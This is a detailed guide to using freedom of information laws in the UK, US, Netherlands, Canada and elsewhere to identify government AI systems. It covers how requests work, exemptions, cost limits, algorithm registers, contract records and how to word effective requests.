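# Using freedom of information law to find out what AI systems governments run

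## How freedom of information law works and what an AI system leaves on file

Freedom of information (FOI) laws give members of the public a right to see records that public bodies hold. Sweden passed the first in 1766. The US Congress passed the federal Freedom of Information Act (the US Act) in 1966, after an eleven-year investigation of government secrecy by the House of Representatives, and the UK Parliament passed the *Freedom of Information Act 2000* (the UK Act) a generation later. By January 2022, 129 countries with over 80 percent of the world's population had such a law, according to Selin and Butcher (2024), in *How Free Is Information?*

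Governments are leaving more and more decisions to software. *Access to Algorithms* (Bloch-Wehba, 2020) lists American programs that direct police patrols, allocate Medicaid benefits, pick out likely tax evaders and put people on watchlists. Private companies sell many of them. People harmed by these programs can sometimes force an explanation in court, but they are often poor and each has to bring their own case. Bloch-Wehba argued that FOI law shifts the work to the press and the public, because requesters need not have been affected by the decision. Journalists, campaigners, researchers and businesses use the law to learn which AI systems governments run, who supplied them and how well they work.

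### The steps of a request

Anyone, including companies and foreigners, may make a request under the UK and US Acts. Local police forces and school districts in the US are covered by state laws instead, and Selin and Butcher found that ten states restrict who may ask. Tennessee accepts requests only from its own citizens, and the US Supreme Court upheld limits of this kind in 2013. A London researcher who wants records on a Memphis police program therefore needs a Tennessee citizen to make the request.

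Public authorities have a duty to answer requests. Under the UK Act, these are the bodies listed in its first schedule, companies wholly owned by the public sector, and anyone a minister designates by order. A minister may designate a contractor that performs an authority's functions, but without such an order, a company that sells software to government has no duty to answer the public. Scottish bodies come under a separate Act of 2002.

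The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) explains in its *Guide to freedom of information* that the right covers any recorded information. This includes records that someone else holds on the authority's behalf, so files on a supplier's server can fall under the law. The right does not cover knowledge that nobody wrote down, so an analyst who remembers why a fraud model ignores pensioners has no duty to write down the reason for a requester.

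An email is enough to make a request. It must give the requester's name and an address for replies, and describe the information wanted. The authority must offer reasonable advice to people who find this difficult. A requester can ask for a dataset in a reusable electronic form, which is useful for analysis.

The authority then normally has 20 working days to say whether it holds the information and to provide it, which the ICO's *Responding to a request* treats as separate duties. It can refuse a request if the work would cost more than a fixed limit, if the request is vexatious, or if the same person asked for much the same thing shortly before. The request covers what the authority held on the day it arrived, with an allowance for deletions that would have happened anyway. On that wording, a council that wipes its system logs every 30 days may go on wiping them, so a requester who wants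 logs has reason to ask early. Deliberately destroying records to prevent their release is a criminal offence.

An authority that relies on an exemption, meaning a ground in the statute for withholding information, must send a refusal notice within the same 20 days, naming the exemption and explaining why it applies. If officials still have to weigh the public interest, they may take longer, but they must estimate when they will decide. In the United States, the rules vary by state. Officials in Nebraska and Mississippi must give every refused requester written reasons, while in Colorado the requester has to ask for them.

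A dissatisfied requester in the UK complains to the authority first and then to the regulator. The regulator was the ICO until 30 September 2026, when the Information Commission took over its functions with the same powers, as the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport announced in *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). The ICO often settled complaints informally. It issued a binding decision notice in about a third of valid complaints, and in about half of those cases it ordered the authority to put something right, for example by releasing records, so roughly one valid complaint in six ended in an order.

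Either side has 28 days to appeal to the First-tier Tribunal, which charges no fee. Its members may look at the disputed information before deciding whether the requester should see it, according to *Information rights*, the government's guide for appellants. Further appeals go to the Upper Tribunal and then the Court of Appeal, and the whole process can take years.

Other jurisdictions follow a similar sequence with different deadlines and appeal bodies. The Dutch Open Government Act (Wet open overheid, or Woo) has been in force since May 2022. Spain's transparency law dates from 2013. EU Regulation 1049/2001 covers documents of the European Parliament, the Council and the Commission.

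| Law | Deadline for an answer | First appeal body | Final court |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Act | 20 working days, longer if the authority must weigh the public interest | The authority itself, then the Information Commission | UK Supreme Court |
| US Act | 20 working days, plus 10 in unusual circumstances | The head of the agency | US Supreme Court |
| US state laws | Usually 3 to 20 working days | The agency in some states, a court in others | Usually the state's highest court |
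| Dutch Woo | 4 weeks, plus 2 | The public body itself, through a formal objection | Administrative Jurisdiction Division of the Council of State |
| Spain's Law 19/2013 | 1 month, plus 1 | Council of Transparency and Good Governance for national bodies (optional before going to court) | Supreme Court |
| EU Regulation 1049/2001 | 15 working days, plus 15 | The institution itself, through a "confirmatory application" | Court of Justice of the EU |

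US state laws share one row in the table but vary widely. Alaska requires its agencies to set up an appeal procedure, whereas a refused requester in Missouri has to sue within a year. Selin and Butcher reported that American courts have generally not enforced deadlines where an agency was short of resources. The two researchers sent 248 state agencies the same simple request for basic information about organisational structure. The strictness of a state's law had little correlation with whether its agencies complied. Agencies with elected heads did better than those under political appointees.

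### Exemptions, harm and the public interest

Exemptions apply to information, not to whole documents. A body that withholds the price from a contract should normally still make a partial release, handing over the rest of the contract.

Some exemptions in the UK Act are absolute, which means an authority may withhold any information they cover without further argument. Information from the security services is an example. Most exemptions are qualified, so the authority must also apply a public interest test and release the information unless the harm that the exemption guards against outweighs the benefit of disclosure. The ICO illustrated this with a request to the BBC for two contracts on licence-fee collection. The regulator accepted that disclosure would probably damage the BBC's commercial interests, but still decided in favour of it because the BBC had to account for its use of public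 money and a consultation on the fee was under way.

Qualified exemptions also differ in whether the authority must prove harm. A briefing to a minister on whether to buy a fraud model is exempt simply because it concerns the making of government policy, although the public interest test still applies. For other subjects, among them law enforcement, defence, audit and commercial interests, the authority has to show "prejudice", the legal word for harm. The ICO, in *The prejudice test*, told authorities to take three steps, which it drew from a tribunal decision of 2006:

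1. Identify the interest that the exemption protects. Damage to any other interest is irrelevant.
2. Show that disclosure could do real harm to that interest, with a causal link between the two.
3. Decide how likely the harm is. If the authority claims that disclosure "would" cause harm, the probability must exceed one half. If it claims only that disclosure "would be likely to", a lower probability will do, provided the risk is real and significant.

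A dispute over parking shows how the second step works. The London borough of Hammersmith and Fulham had a policy on which illegally parked vehicles to tow. It withheld the detailed criteria, arguing that drivers who knew them would park illegally wherever they risked only a fine. The tribunal found no evidence that such drivers existed. It added that publication might reduce illegal parking if people realised that towing was more likely than they had thought.

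Public bodies make the same argument about fraud models, that claimants who know the risk factors will avoid them. The parking case means they cannot merely assert this. But the two situations differ, because the drivers would have faced a substantial fine anyway, while a dishonest claimant whom the model does not flag may pay nothing.

Absolute exemptions can also be challenged. Section 44 of the UK Act exempts information whose disclosure another law prohibits. *A right to information in domestic law* (Graham and Trueblood, 2026) discusses an Upper Tribunal decision which found that the operation of this section breaches the right of access to information under Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights. Several British regulators are subject to such prohibitions, so the ruling could affect requests for information that companies have given them.

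Legislatures elsewhere have combined the harm and public interest tests differently. Under the EU Regulation, an institution that withholds a record to protect defence or public security must show harm but need not weigh the public interest, while one that does so to protect commercial interests must do both. The US Act has nine exemptions and no general public interest test, though since 2016 agencies may withhold most kinds of record only where they reasonably foresee harm from release. State laws can be far more complicated. Tennessee's law had two exemptions in 1957 and 538 by 2018, though what it covered changed little in substance.

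When the existence of a record is itself sensitive, a public body may "neither confirm nor deny" that it holds the record. American lawyers call this a Glomar response.

### Ten layers of an AI system

"How does the system work?" is too broad a question for a records officer, who needs to know which documents to look for. Information about an AI system comes in layers, each recorded in separate documents and often held by a different person or organization.

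In an invented example, an English city council that pays housing benefit buys a model from a software supplier to detect fraud. The supplier trained the model on 60,000 old claims from the council's files. The model gives every new claim a score from 0 to 100, and those scoring above 70 go to an investigator.

| Layer | Records in the invented case | Usual holder |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | An entry in the council's software inventory; staff emails that mention scores | Council |
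| Purpose | The business case, with the savings that managers expected | Council |
| Supplier | The tender notice and the invoices | Council |
| Contract | The signed agreement, with its terms on price, data ownership and audit | Council and supplier |
| Design documents | The list of inputs, such as recent changes of address; the reasons for choosing 70 as the cut-off | Supplier, with copies of some at the council |
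| Source code (the human-readable instructions of a program) | The programs that prepare the data, train the model and calculate scores | Supplier, unless council staff wrote them |
| Model weights (the numbers that a model acquires in training) | The figures that fix how far each change of address raises a score | Supplier, or a file on the council's own machines |
| Training data | The 60,000 claims and the outcome of each | Council for the originals, supplier for the version it prepared |
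| Evaluations (tests of how a system performs) | Error rates on claims that the supplier kept out of training; a comparison of wrongly flagged claims by age or nationality | Supplier for laboratory tests, council for its own pilot and impact assessments |
| Logs of use | Each claim's score, its date and what the investigator then decided | Council, or supplier on the council's behalf |

Whether a request can reach a record depends as much on who holds it as on what it is. A request can probably reach logs on the supplier's server, because the supplier keeps them for the council. It probably can't reach the supplier's own source code unless the contract gives the council a copy or a right to one. Even then, officials may dispute that code or weights count as records. A requester who obtains the contract early learns which situation applies.

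Joshi (2021) observed in *Freedom of Information Law in the Age of Opaque Machines* that requests often fail because the system's designers never produced the relevant documentation or the agency using the system never took custody of it. Several organisations may also be responsible for different parts of a system. If the council's model draws on income data from the national tax authority, both may have the data-sharing agreement on file, so a requester refused by one can try the other.

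Many legal scholars have doubted that disclosing how such software works does much good. They point out that trade secrecy protects the code and that few of the people a decision affects could understand it. Bloch-Wehba replied that scholars had dismissed disclosure too quickly, and that the main obstacle was the shift to private suppliers and automation, more than the sophistication of the methods. The invented case supports part of each view. The council could publish every line of code without telling a tenant whether the model wrongly flags people who move often. She could learn that from an evaluation, without any training in programming.

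### Three kinds of system and their records

Which records on the list exist, and which are worth requesting, depends on the technology. Officials and suppliers call at least three kinds of program "AI".

A rule-based program applies conditions that people wrote. The council's previous system, for example, flagged any claim whose bank account also appeared on three others. It used a list of rules that a person could apply by hand, with no weights or training data, so a requester who obtained the list could learn most of how the system worked. But staff add and drop rules over the years, so an undated list may describe a system that is no longer in use.

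The purchased model is a statistical risk model, which estimates the chance of an outcome from patterns in past cases. The list of inputs shows that changes of address count, but only the weights show by how much. In a simple model with a dozen inputs, the weights fit on one page and a lay reader can follow them. In a model that combines thousands of decision trees, they are a large file that is hard to interpret without software to run it, and Joshi noted that the written documentation of machine-learning systems may not capture how they function. The description of the training data is then especially useful. If "fraud" in those 60,000 old claims meant only that an investigator had opened a case, not that anyone had proved wrongdoing, the model learned which people investigators had tended to suspect.

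General-purpose language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, leave different records. Suppose the council has one read each claim file and draft a note on whether to investigate. The developer usually hasn't given the council the source code, weights or training data, and even the firm that sold the service may be a reseller without access to them. The council's own files contain the licence, the model's name and version, the results of any trial, and the prompt, which is the written instructions staff gave the model. The prompt does not fix the result as a list of rules would, because the model can draft different notes from the same file on different days, and the developer can replace one version with another. Logs of inputs and outputs are therefore the best evidence of what the system did to claimants. They may also be the only evidence, because a caseworker can paste a claim into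 a public chatbot without any purchase, business case or contract, leaving only the history in a personal account.

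## Finding signs of a system before filing a request

Officials can easily refuse a request for "all records about AI" on grounds of cost, and any answer depends on what they take AI to mean. A request that names a system, a supplier or a document is harder to avoid. The names are often already public in government registers, contract notices, spending data, impact assessments, official letters and replies to other people's requests. Each of these sources has gaps, so it helps to check several.

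### Official registers

An algorithm register is a government's published list of the automated systems its bodies use. The table compares four national registers. The counts come from *Designing transparency for government AI*, an April 2026 article on the OECD's website; the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026); Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026); and *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a study by Das, Tessono and colleagues.

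| Register | Size | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) | 125 records in April 2026 | Government policy, binding on central departments and many of their agencies, with no statute behind it |
| Dutch Algorithm Register | 1,450 descriptions in June 2026; 513 organisations had joined | No statutory duty, though ministries have made promises to parliament |
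| US federal AI use case inventory | 3,611 use cases from 56 agencies in April 2026 | Statute, with instructions from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) |
| Canadian federal AI Register | 409 systems from 42 bodies, in a first version of November 2025 | A commitment in the federal AI strategy |

These totals are a poor guide to which government uses the most AI, because each government counts different things. The US inventory includes projects at every stage, and agencies had deployed or piloted only 1,818 of the 3,611. Das and colleagues found that 86 percent of the Canadian systems serve internal purposes, and many of those would not qualify for the British list.

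The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) requires a record for a tool that has reached the pilot stage and either significantly influences decisions that affect the public or deals with the public directly. Whether a tool needs a record depends more on how it is used than on its technology. A program that turns handwriting into text needs a record if it reads application forms, because it might misread some applicants' writing and harm their chances, but not if it digitises an archive. A civil servant who summarises meetings with Microsoft Copilot doesn't have to report it either.

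In the written answer *Government Departments* (UK Parliament, 2026), technology minister Ian Murray described how the standard is enforced. Before a team receives a budget for a tool the standard covers, it must commit to publishing a record. This gives officials little reason to register tools they paid for years ago. The government also set a target for existing tools, and by the end of 2025 departments had published records for all those they had identified by March of that year. But the target left out the departments' associated public bodies, and Murray said that no single mechanism counts every AI tool in use. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many tools the departments failed to identify.

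The Dutch register is much larger, partly because it includes municipalities. Amsterdam had 69 entries in June 2026, while Maastricht had joined without publishing anything and Gouda had not joined. An empty page may mean that a city uses no algorithms or that nobody has filled in the form. The state secretary responsible, E. van Marum, decided not to make registration a legal duty for the time being, according to a letter in *Informatie- en communicatietechnologie (ICT)* (2025), a file of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament. Van Marum asked the government's own auditors to check whether the register was complete. Another Tweede Kamer letter shows that the tax office had dealt with only 39 of the 84 algorithms it classed as impactful and had published 35 descriptions.

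The Dutch Algorithm Register is especially useful to requesters because an entry can name the impact assessment behind a system, which they can then request by name. For example, the entry for a decision tree that helps health inspectors prioritise new care providers lists a data protection impact assessment.

US federal agencies must report their AI uses under the 2023 National Defense Authorization Act and an April 2025 memo, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). The resulting inventory covers only federal agencies, so it will not include a city police program. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) also lets agencies report ordinary commercial software in consolidated form, certifying that they use such products without describing each use.

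Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* lists further problems with the inventories. Agencies report on themselves, and some offices are unsure what to include. Some entries lack a unique identifier, which makes it hard to follow a system from one year to the next. The inventories also omit AI deployed through DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting initiative. Sources disagree on how much the inventory grew in a year. Global Government Forum put the growth at 105 percent, from a 2024 total of 1,757, while Brookings put it at 69 percent, which fits the 2024 total of 2,133 in PYMNTS's *Washington Is Putting AI to Work Across Federal Agencies*. Anyone comparing years needs to know which version of the inventory each figure comes from.

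Canada's register covers 42 of more than 200 federal bodies. It excludes AI embedded in low-risk commercial products such as spell checkers, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025). Das and colleagues found that 24.4 percent of entries do not specify what data the system uses, and that others use only phrases like "internal documents". Officials compiled the first version from existing records, including impact assessments, answers to parliamentary questions and responses to access to information requests, the Canadian term for FOI requests. They then sent the entries to departments to verify. A second version is due by the end of 2026, and the work was on schedule in June, according to the Government of Canada's *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment* (2026).

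### Police, migration and security systems

The largest deliberate omissions concern police and security. The British policy borrows its exemptions from the UK Act. Officials are to imagine an FOI request for a tool's full internal record, publish whatever they would release, and remove or blur the rest. If they would neither confirm nor deny that the tool exists, they should publish no record. The register won't help a requester who suspects such a tool exists, and a request will probably help little.

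The mandatory scheme does not cover British police forces. In January 2026 the House of Lords debated an amendment that would have required them to disclose their algorithmic tools through the ATRS. Hansard's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026) records that Lord Katz opposed it for the government, arguing that the standard was meant for departments, that its technical detail would not help the public, and that disclosing every tool could compromise police tactics. No law requires forces to complete ATRS reports, but another speaker pointed out that the College of Policing already expects them to in its professional guidance.

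The government promised a separate police register instead. The National Police Chiefs' Council expected a first version in autumn 2026, according to its *New AI centre to free up frontline time*. The register will probably have similar gaps, because it is "expected to align with FOI [freedom of information] exemptions", according to a government factsheet quoted in Statewatch's *England and Wales growing gap between power and regulation of police AI*. Chief constables will apparently have no legal duty to complete it, though the government says it will act if they don't.

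Lord Katz's point about tactics is a stronger reason to withhold some details, such as what triggers an alert, than to hide that a tool exists. The law professor Teresa Scassa noted in *Canada's proposed AI Register* that the Dutch register has 13 entries on policing, including facial recognition and predictive policing. The Dutch justice and migration ministries identified 32 systems that they had to publish, but a Tweede Kamer letter allows organisations to withhold information where registration would harm, for example, criminal investigations. They must then keep an internal record, so requesters can ask for that record, or at least for the number of systems in it.

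In the United States, the inventory rules exempt the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies. The Department of Justice listed 315 entries for 2025 but acknowledged withholding some information, according to FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement*.

Canada's register includes systems that its border agency uses to give risk scores to packages and flag travellers. One of them, SSAName3, draws on 28 banks of personal data, more than any other system on the list. Das and colleagues found that the entry for a program that detects prohibited items in air transport barely specifies the program's data or users. Scassa expects the final register to leave out some security and law enforcement uses.

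### Contracts and spending

Governments advertise large contracts and announce who won them on sites such as Find a Tender in the UK, SAM.gov in the US and Tenders Electronic Daily in the EU. A notice usually gives the buyer, the supplier, the value and the dates, and the tender documents may describe what the buyer wanted the software to do. In the earlier example, a notice from the council for "benefit fraud analytics" would provide most of the details needed for a first request.

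Searching for "artificial intelligence" will miss many procurement notices for AI systems, because buyers describe the task instead. "Risk scoring", "case prioritisation" and "data matching" are better search terms, and a supplier's name is better still. Once one council's notice shows which company supplies its fraud detection model, a search for that company will find notices from its other customers.

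Spending data may show small purchases that needed no tender. English councils, for example, must publish payments above £500. Regular payments also suggest that a system is still in use. But an entry often has little more than a supplier, a date and an amount. That is enough to identify the system if the supplier sells only one product, but not if it is a company like Microsoft, which supplied 46 of the systems on Canada's register.

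Purchasing records don't show systems that government bodies built themselves. These made up 43.3 percent of the Canadian systems, compared with 38.1 percent that came from outside vendors. Suppliers also add AI features to software that an office has used for years, and these additions may not need a new contract.

The records may not all be in one place. The Home Office has no central record of individual police forces' contracts or suppliers, according to the UK Parliament's *National Crime Agency and Police*. A researcher surveying police AI across England and Wales therefore has to search the notices of 43 forces.

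Officials may be more cautious about contracts than the law requires. In the same Lords debate, Baroness Neville-Rolfe asked who had won a contract for a police technology strategy. Lord Katz did not have the details and warned that they might be commercially confidential. Baroness Brinton, who remembered the passage of the Procurement Act, objected that a contract's terms can be confidential but its existence and the supplier's name should be public. Katz agreed to share what the Act allowed.

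### Assessments, letters and other people's requests

Many governments require officials to assess a system's risks before using it. Canada has required an Algorithmic Impact Assessment for automated decision systems since 2019. Departments are meant to publish these assessments, but Scassa found that only some are available. Australia instead requires agencies to publish a general statement on their use of AI. University of Sydney researchers found that many of these statements were hard to find or uninformative (ADM+S Centre, *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds*, 2026). If no assessment is published, officials may never have done one, may have kept it internal, or may have no system to assess. Requesting the assessment can sometimes show which is true.

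Annual reports, parliamentary answers and ministers' letters also mention systems in passing. *Crime and Policing Bill* (Katz, 2026), a letter sent to peers after the Lords debate, gave examples of how police use AI. Ministers choose which examples to include, so such letters are better evidence that the tools they mention exist than that there are no others. Letters to the public can be more revealing. The style of some letters from the UK tax authority led one tax adviser to ask whether AI had helped to write them.

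Other people's requests are perhaps the best free source. The charity mySociety runs WhatDoTheyKnow, a website that sends FOI requests to British public bodies and publishes the replies. At a mySociety event, Morgan Currie of the University of Edinburgh explained how she and Alli Spring had used the site to study fraud detection at the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs most of the British benefits system. Colleagues had told Currie that there was too little public information to do this.

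The two researchers searched the site for requests to the DWP about automation and benefit fraud, and found 51. They read these in date order, alongside the public documents and news stories the requesters had cited. Many requests began with the department's annual report, which tends to mention automation briefly to show that officials are doing something about fraud. By combining the replies, the researchers learned the names of five machine-learning models, some of the data behind them, and several organisations the department shares data with. Currie called this the "FOIA mosaic method".

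Searching the site cannot reveal a system that nobody has suspected, or replies sent to requesters who used private email. But it can save a newcomer months, because someone may already have obtained the document or learned which wording led to a refusal.

Gabriel Geiger, a journalist at the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, said at the same event that he usually contacts the press office before making a request. He asks which AI software the body uses, what it is called, what type of data it uses and whether a private company is involved. These questions are too basic to alarm anyone, and the answers make it harder for officials to reject a later request as too broad.

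### Registers built by outsiders

Some researchers and campaigners have compiled such scattered finds into their own registers. The Public Law Project, a British legal charity, launched the Tracking Automated Government (TAG) register in February 2023 with 41 tools. At the time, the government had explained only six under its official ATRS, according to the charity's *The Tracking Automated Government register* (2023). By October, the TAG register had grown to 55 tools.

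*Updated PLP resource on government's use of automatic decision making* (Stuart, 2024), a post on the welfare advice site rightsnet, gives a breakdown from August 2024. The total was still 55, and FOI requests had uncovered or helped to explain 46 of the tools (83.6 percent). The charity rated transparency as low for 38 tools and high for only one. Just under half of the tools had a public assessment of how they might affect people with legally protected characteristics, such as a disability.

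The official list has since grown larger than the charity's. An undated count in Tesseract Academy's *The closest thing to a public register of government AI* found 136 ATRS records from 73 public bodies. The charity looked for systems that might be unfair or unlawful, including tools used by police forces, local councils and immigration officials. The UK government's *Find out how algorithmic tools are used in public organisations* shows that many of the official entries are for chatbots, drafting aids and calculators. The official list also includes some consequential systems, such as tools for assessing offenders' risk of reoffending and a model that predicts how businesses will respond to tax debt collection.

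The charity's register had seven DWP tools in 2024, including fraud detection pilots concerning housing, savings and undeclared partners. Tesseract counted six DWP records on the official list, but one is for a tool that helps users search guidance, so the similar totals do not mean that the department has published what the campaigners found. One model on the official list was also the subject of requests that Currie studied. It risk-assesses people who ask for an advance on Universal Credit, the main British benefit.

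Joanna Redden of Western University built a Canadian TAG register from news reports, parliamentary documents and access requests. In April 2024 the register listed 303 tools, according to CTV News' *Federal government used AI in hundreds of initiatives, new research database shows*. That count included past uses as well as current ones. The government published its own list more than a year and a half later.

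Unlike officials, the compilers of an outside register have no reason to flatter the government, but they cannot make departments report changes, so entries can go out of date. The total in the Public Law Project's register did not change between October 2023 and August 2024, although departments were certainly adopting new tools. A requester should treat an old entry as a lead and first ask whether the system is still in use.

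### Estimating how many systems are missing

Comparing two incomplete lists can give a rough estimate of how many systems are missing from both. Biologists use the same method to count fish. They catch some, mark and release them, and later check what share of a second catch is marked.

The following figures are invented. A government's register lists 60 systems. Requesters, working independently, have found 50, of which 20 are also on the register. The lists therefore contain 60 + 50 − 20 = 90 different systems. Since the register includes 20 of the 50 that requesters found, or 40 percent, it may include about 40 percent of all systems. If 60 is 40 percent of the total, the total is 150:

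60 × 50 / 20 = 150

That would leave 60 systems on neither list. Even under ideal conditions, chance alone would give the estimate a margin of error of about 40 systems either way.

The calculation assumes that being on one list makes a system neither more nor less likely to be on the other, which is rarely quite true. Canada's official register breaks this assumption because its compilers drew on access to information responses. Suppose officials in the invented case copied ten more systems from requesters' findings. The register would grow to 70 and the overlap to 30, and the estimate would fall from 150 to about 117, even though the number of systems in use had not changed. The estimate would be too high if journalists looking for a scoop ignored registered systems. If they still found 50 systems but only 10 were on the register, the estimate would double to 300.

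Both lists must also count systems in the same way. A fraud model used by three departments may appear as one system on one list and three on the other. If the model has different names on the two lists, a researcher may miss the match, which makes the overlap too small and the estimate too high.

Secret systems cause a worse problem. Suppose the government has another 100 systems that it keeps off the register and will neither confirm nor deny to requesters. The counts of 60, 50 and 20 do not change, so the estimate remains 150 when the true total is 250. The British rules make this error likely, since the grounds for leaving a tool off the register are largely the same as those for refusing a request. Adding a third list, such as one compiled from contract notices, would help only if some of the secret systems appeared on it.

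## Writing the request and what requests have returned

Even when a requester knows which system to ask about, the wording of the request affects what it costs and how easily officials can refuse it.

### Function or "AI", documents or explanations

Currie and Spring (2025), in *Algorithmic Accountability in the UK*, describe DWP replies that show the risk of letting officials interpret the word "AI". When two requesters asked how the department used AI to monitor social media, it replied that it did not do so and held no information. Another request later revealed a DWP team that examines the social media of people suspected of fraud. Both answers may be true, since staff can read posts without AI, but someone who stopped at the first would not have learned of the team. The DWP also said that its Targeted Case Reviews, which check a sample of existing claims, use automation but no machine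 learning, so a request for "machine learning tools" would have missed them.

A request is safer if it describes what the software does, for example "any tool that scores, ranks or flags claims". This wording covers both a list of rules and a statistical model, so the requester doesn't need to know which one the office uses. But it is broad, because a spreadsheet that sorts claims by date also ranks them. Adding the tool's purpose, and its name if known, keeps the search small.

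Requesters also have to choose between asking for documents and asking for explanations. Officials need not write an answer to a question such as "Why does the model treat a change of address as suspicious?" if the answer is not already on file. A named document is easier for them to find. Between July 2019 and August 2021, the DWP released lightly redacted copies in response to four requests for specific documents, such as data-sharing agreements, but refused general questions about its fraud analytics or answered them only in part. Four requests are limited evidence, though, and in autumn 2020 the DWP also refused requests for named documents about its new risk and intelligence service.

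Short factual questions are still useful. The answers to them established that DWP staff had built the model for Universal Credit advances themselves, and that it went live in May 2022. They also showed that caseworkers receive a random sample of claims the model did not score as high risk, without knowing which these are. An outsider could hardly have named the documents containing these facts. It therefore makes sense to ask a few factual questions and then list the documents wanted.

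In Britain, a requester who does not know what exists may ask broadly and receive nothing, because an authority can refuse the whole request if it expects to exceed the cost limit. The ICO took this position on a request for its own records, telling the requester that it did not have to search up to the limit. Several narrow requests are less risky, but splitting a large request does not avoid the limit. An authority may add together the costs of requests for similar information that arrive within 60 working days of each other from one person or from people acting together.

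### A weak request and a better one

A resident who suspects that the council in the earlier example scores benefit claims might write:

> Please send me all records about your use of AI in benefits, and explain how the algorithm decides who is a fraudster.

The request has no dates and names no documents. It also assumes that an algorithm makes the decision, so the council could truthfully reply that its investigators decide every case. A better version would be:

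> Since 1 January 2025, has the council used any tool that scores, ranks or flags housing benefit claims for extra checks, whether or not you would call it AI? If so, please tell me its name and supplier, and send me (1) the current contract, including its schedules; (2) the latest data protection impact assessment; (3) the latest report on the tool's error rates, whether the council or the supplier wrote it; and (4) the number of claims that the tool flagged in 2025, and the number of those that investigators found to be fraudulent or incorrect. Please send the figures as a spreadsheet. If the work would exceed the cost limit, please tell me which item is responsible and how I could narrow it.

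The phrase "extra checks" is deliberate. The DWP told one requester that its advances model flags claims "as having the potential for a high risk of incorrectness", not for fraud investigation, so the department might have simply answered no to a question about fraud flags.

The format of the records matters when a requester plans to analyse them. *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (2026) describes requests to US jurisdictions for police reports, which the researchers needed to test a race-blind charging tool. Some agencies sent separate files, while others merged many reports into a single PDF, and the researchers had to build an inventory by hand before they could begin.

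Many people now have a chatbot draft the request. The ICO's *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) confirms that such requests are generally valid, even if they cite decisions that do not exist. But records officers told the ICO that these requests can be very long, repetitive and wider in scope, without clearly stating what information is wanted. A requester who uses a chatbot should cut the draft down to the questions and the list of documents.

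### The UK cost limit

Section 12 of the UK Act, *Exemption where cost of compliance exceeds appropriate limit*, allows an authority to refuse a request if it estimates that the work would cost more than a set amount. This is £600 for central government and £450 for most other bodies, including councils, police forces and universities. The *Freedom of Information and Data Protection (Appropriate Limit and Fees) Regulations 2004* price staff time at £25 an hour, so the limit works as a number of hours:

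£600 / £25 = 24 hours

£450 / £25 = 18 hours

Only four activities count towards the cost limit: establishing whether the authority holds the information, finding it, retrieving it and extracting it from other material. The same rate applies whoever does the work, including outside contractors, according to the ICO's *Charging a fee and cost limits*. This helps people who ask about AI systems, because if a council's supplier charges £150 an hour for an engineer to export the logs, the council must still count that time at £25 an hour.

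Suppose the weak request turns up 4,000 emails that mention AI, and an officer needs one minute to check whether each one concerns benefits. That takes about 67 hours, or £1,667, nearly four times the council's limit. The better version might take five hours, or £125. A requester can use the same arithmetic to choose a sample. If it takes five minutes to find the model's score in a claim file, 18 hours is enough for 216 files. The council could refuse a request for 5,000 scores on cost grounds, but not a request for 200.

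An authority can refuse a request on cost grounds without first doing the work, but its estimate must be reasonable. In a tribunal judgment published on Open Court Data, a university estimated that one request would take over 100 hours, which comes to at least £2,500 against a limit of £450. The authority has no legal duty to show its calculation, but the ICO considers it good practice, so it is worth asking for after a refusal.

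An authority that refuses a request on cost must still say whether it holds the information, unless finding that out would itself exceed the cost limit. It must usually also advise the requester on how to narrow the request, as the ICO's *Requests where the cost of compliance exceeds the appropriate limit (section 12)* explains. Chen (2025), in *AI-Driven Document Redaction in UK Public Authorities*, relied on this duty to advise after several bodies refused a set of questions because of the cost of answering. Chen narrowed the requests to specific items, such as manuals used by the FOI team, and pointed out that the bodies could now answer within the limit, but some still did not answer.

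The time officials spend blacking out exempt passages does not count towards the limit. But if the redaction would be a serious burden, they can refuse the request as vexatious. Chen cites two cases in which this argument succeeded, one involving Salford City Council in 2012 and one involving the Home Office in 2019. A request for thousands of emails may therefore fail even if officials could find them all quickly.

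An authority may choose to do the work above the limit and charge for it. Under the ICO's *Fees that may be charged*, the charge can include time spent communicating the information as well as searching for it. The limits are in dispute. In *Freedom of Information in the news*, the data journalist Miller (2026) reported in October that the Society of Radiographers and a parliamentary group on workplace safety had asked the health secretary to lift the cost limit. Miller asked whether the limits should be made more generous rather than cut, but doubted that the government would agree.

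### Fees and waivers in the United States

The US Act has no equivalent ceiling on hours. Agencies instead charge fees that depend on who is asking. Commercial requesters pay for searching, reviewing and copying. Journalists and researchers at educational or scientific institutions pay only for copying, with the first 100 pages free. Everyone else gets 100 free pages and two free hours of searching, and pays for the rest.

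If an agency needs 30 hours to search for records about a risk model and charges $40 an hour, an ordinary member of the public owes $1,120 for the 28 hours that are not free, while a reporter owes nothing for the search. Requesters should state which category they belong to and the most they are willing to pay.

Anyone can also ask for a fee waiver. The agency must waive or reduce the fee if disclosure is likely to contribute significantly to public understanding of what the government does and is not primarily in the requester's commercial interest. A stronger application explains what the records would add to what is already public, and how the requester will analyse and publish them. Saying that AI is important is not enough. A company that wants a competitor's contract will probably have to pay. State laws set their own fees, and many allow agencies to charge for staff time.

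### New records and database queries

FOI laws give access to existing records and do not require public bodies to create new ones. If a resident asks whether a council's model is biased, the council does not have to test it to answer. If it has never compared the model's error rates by nationality, it can truthfully reply that it holds no such comparison.

The rule is harder to apply to databases, where the answer to a question may exist only as scattered entries until someone runs a query. British law is fairly generous to requesters. It treats a council that holds every score as also holding the number of scores above 70, because counting them takes no expert judgement. The council could decline to produce a statistical study of why some claimants score higher, because that does take expert judgement.

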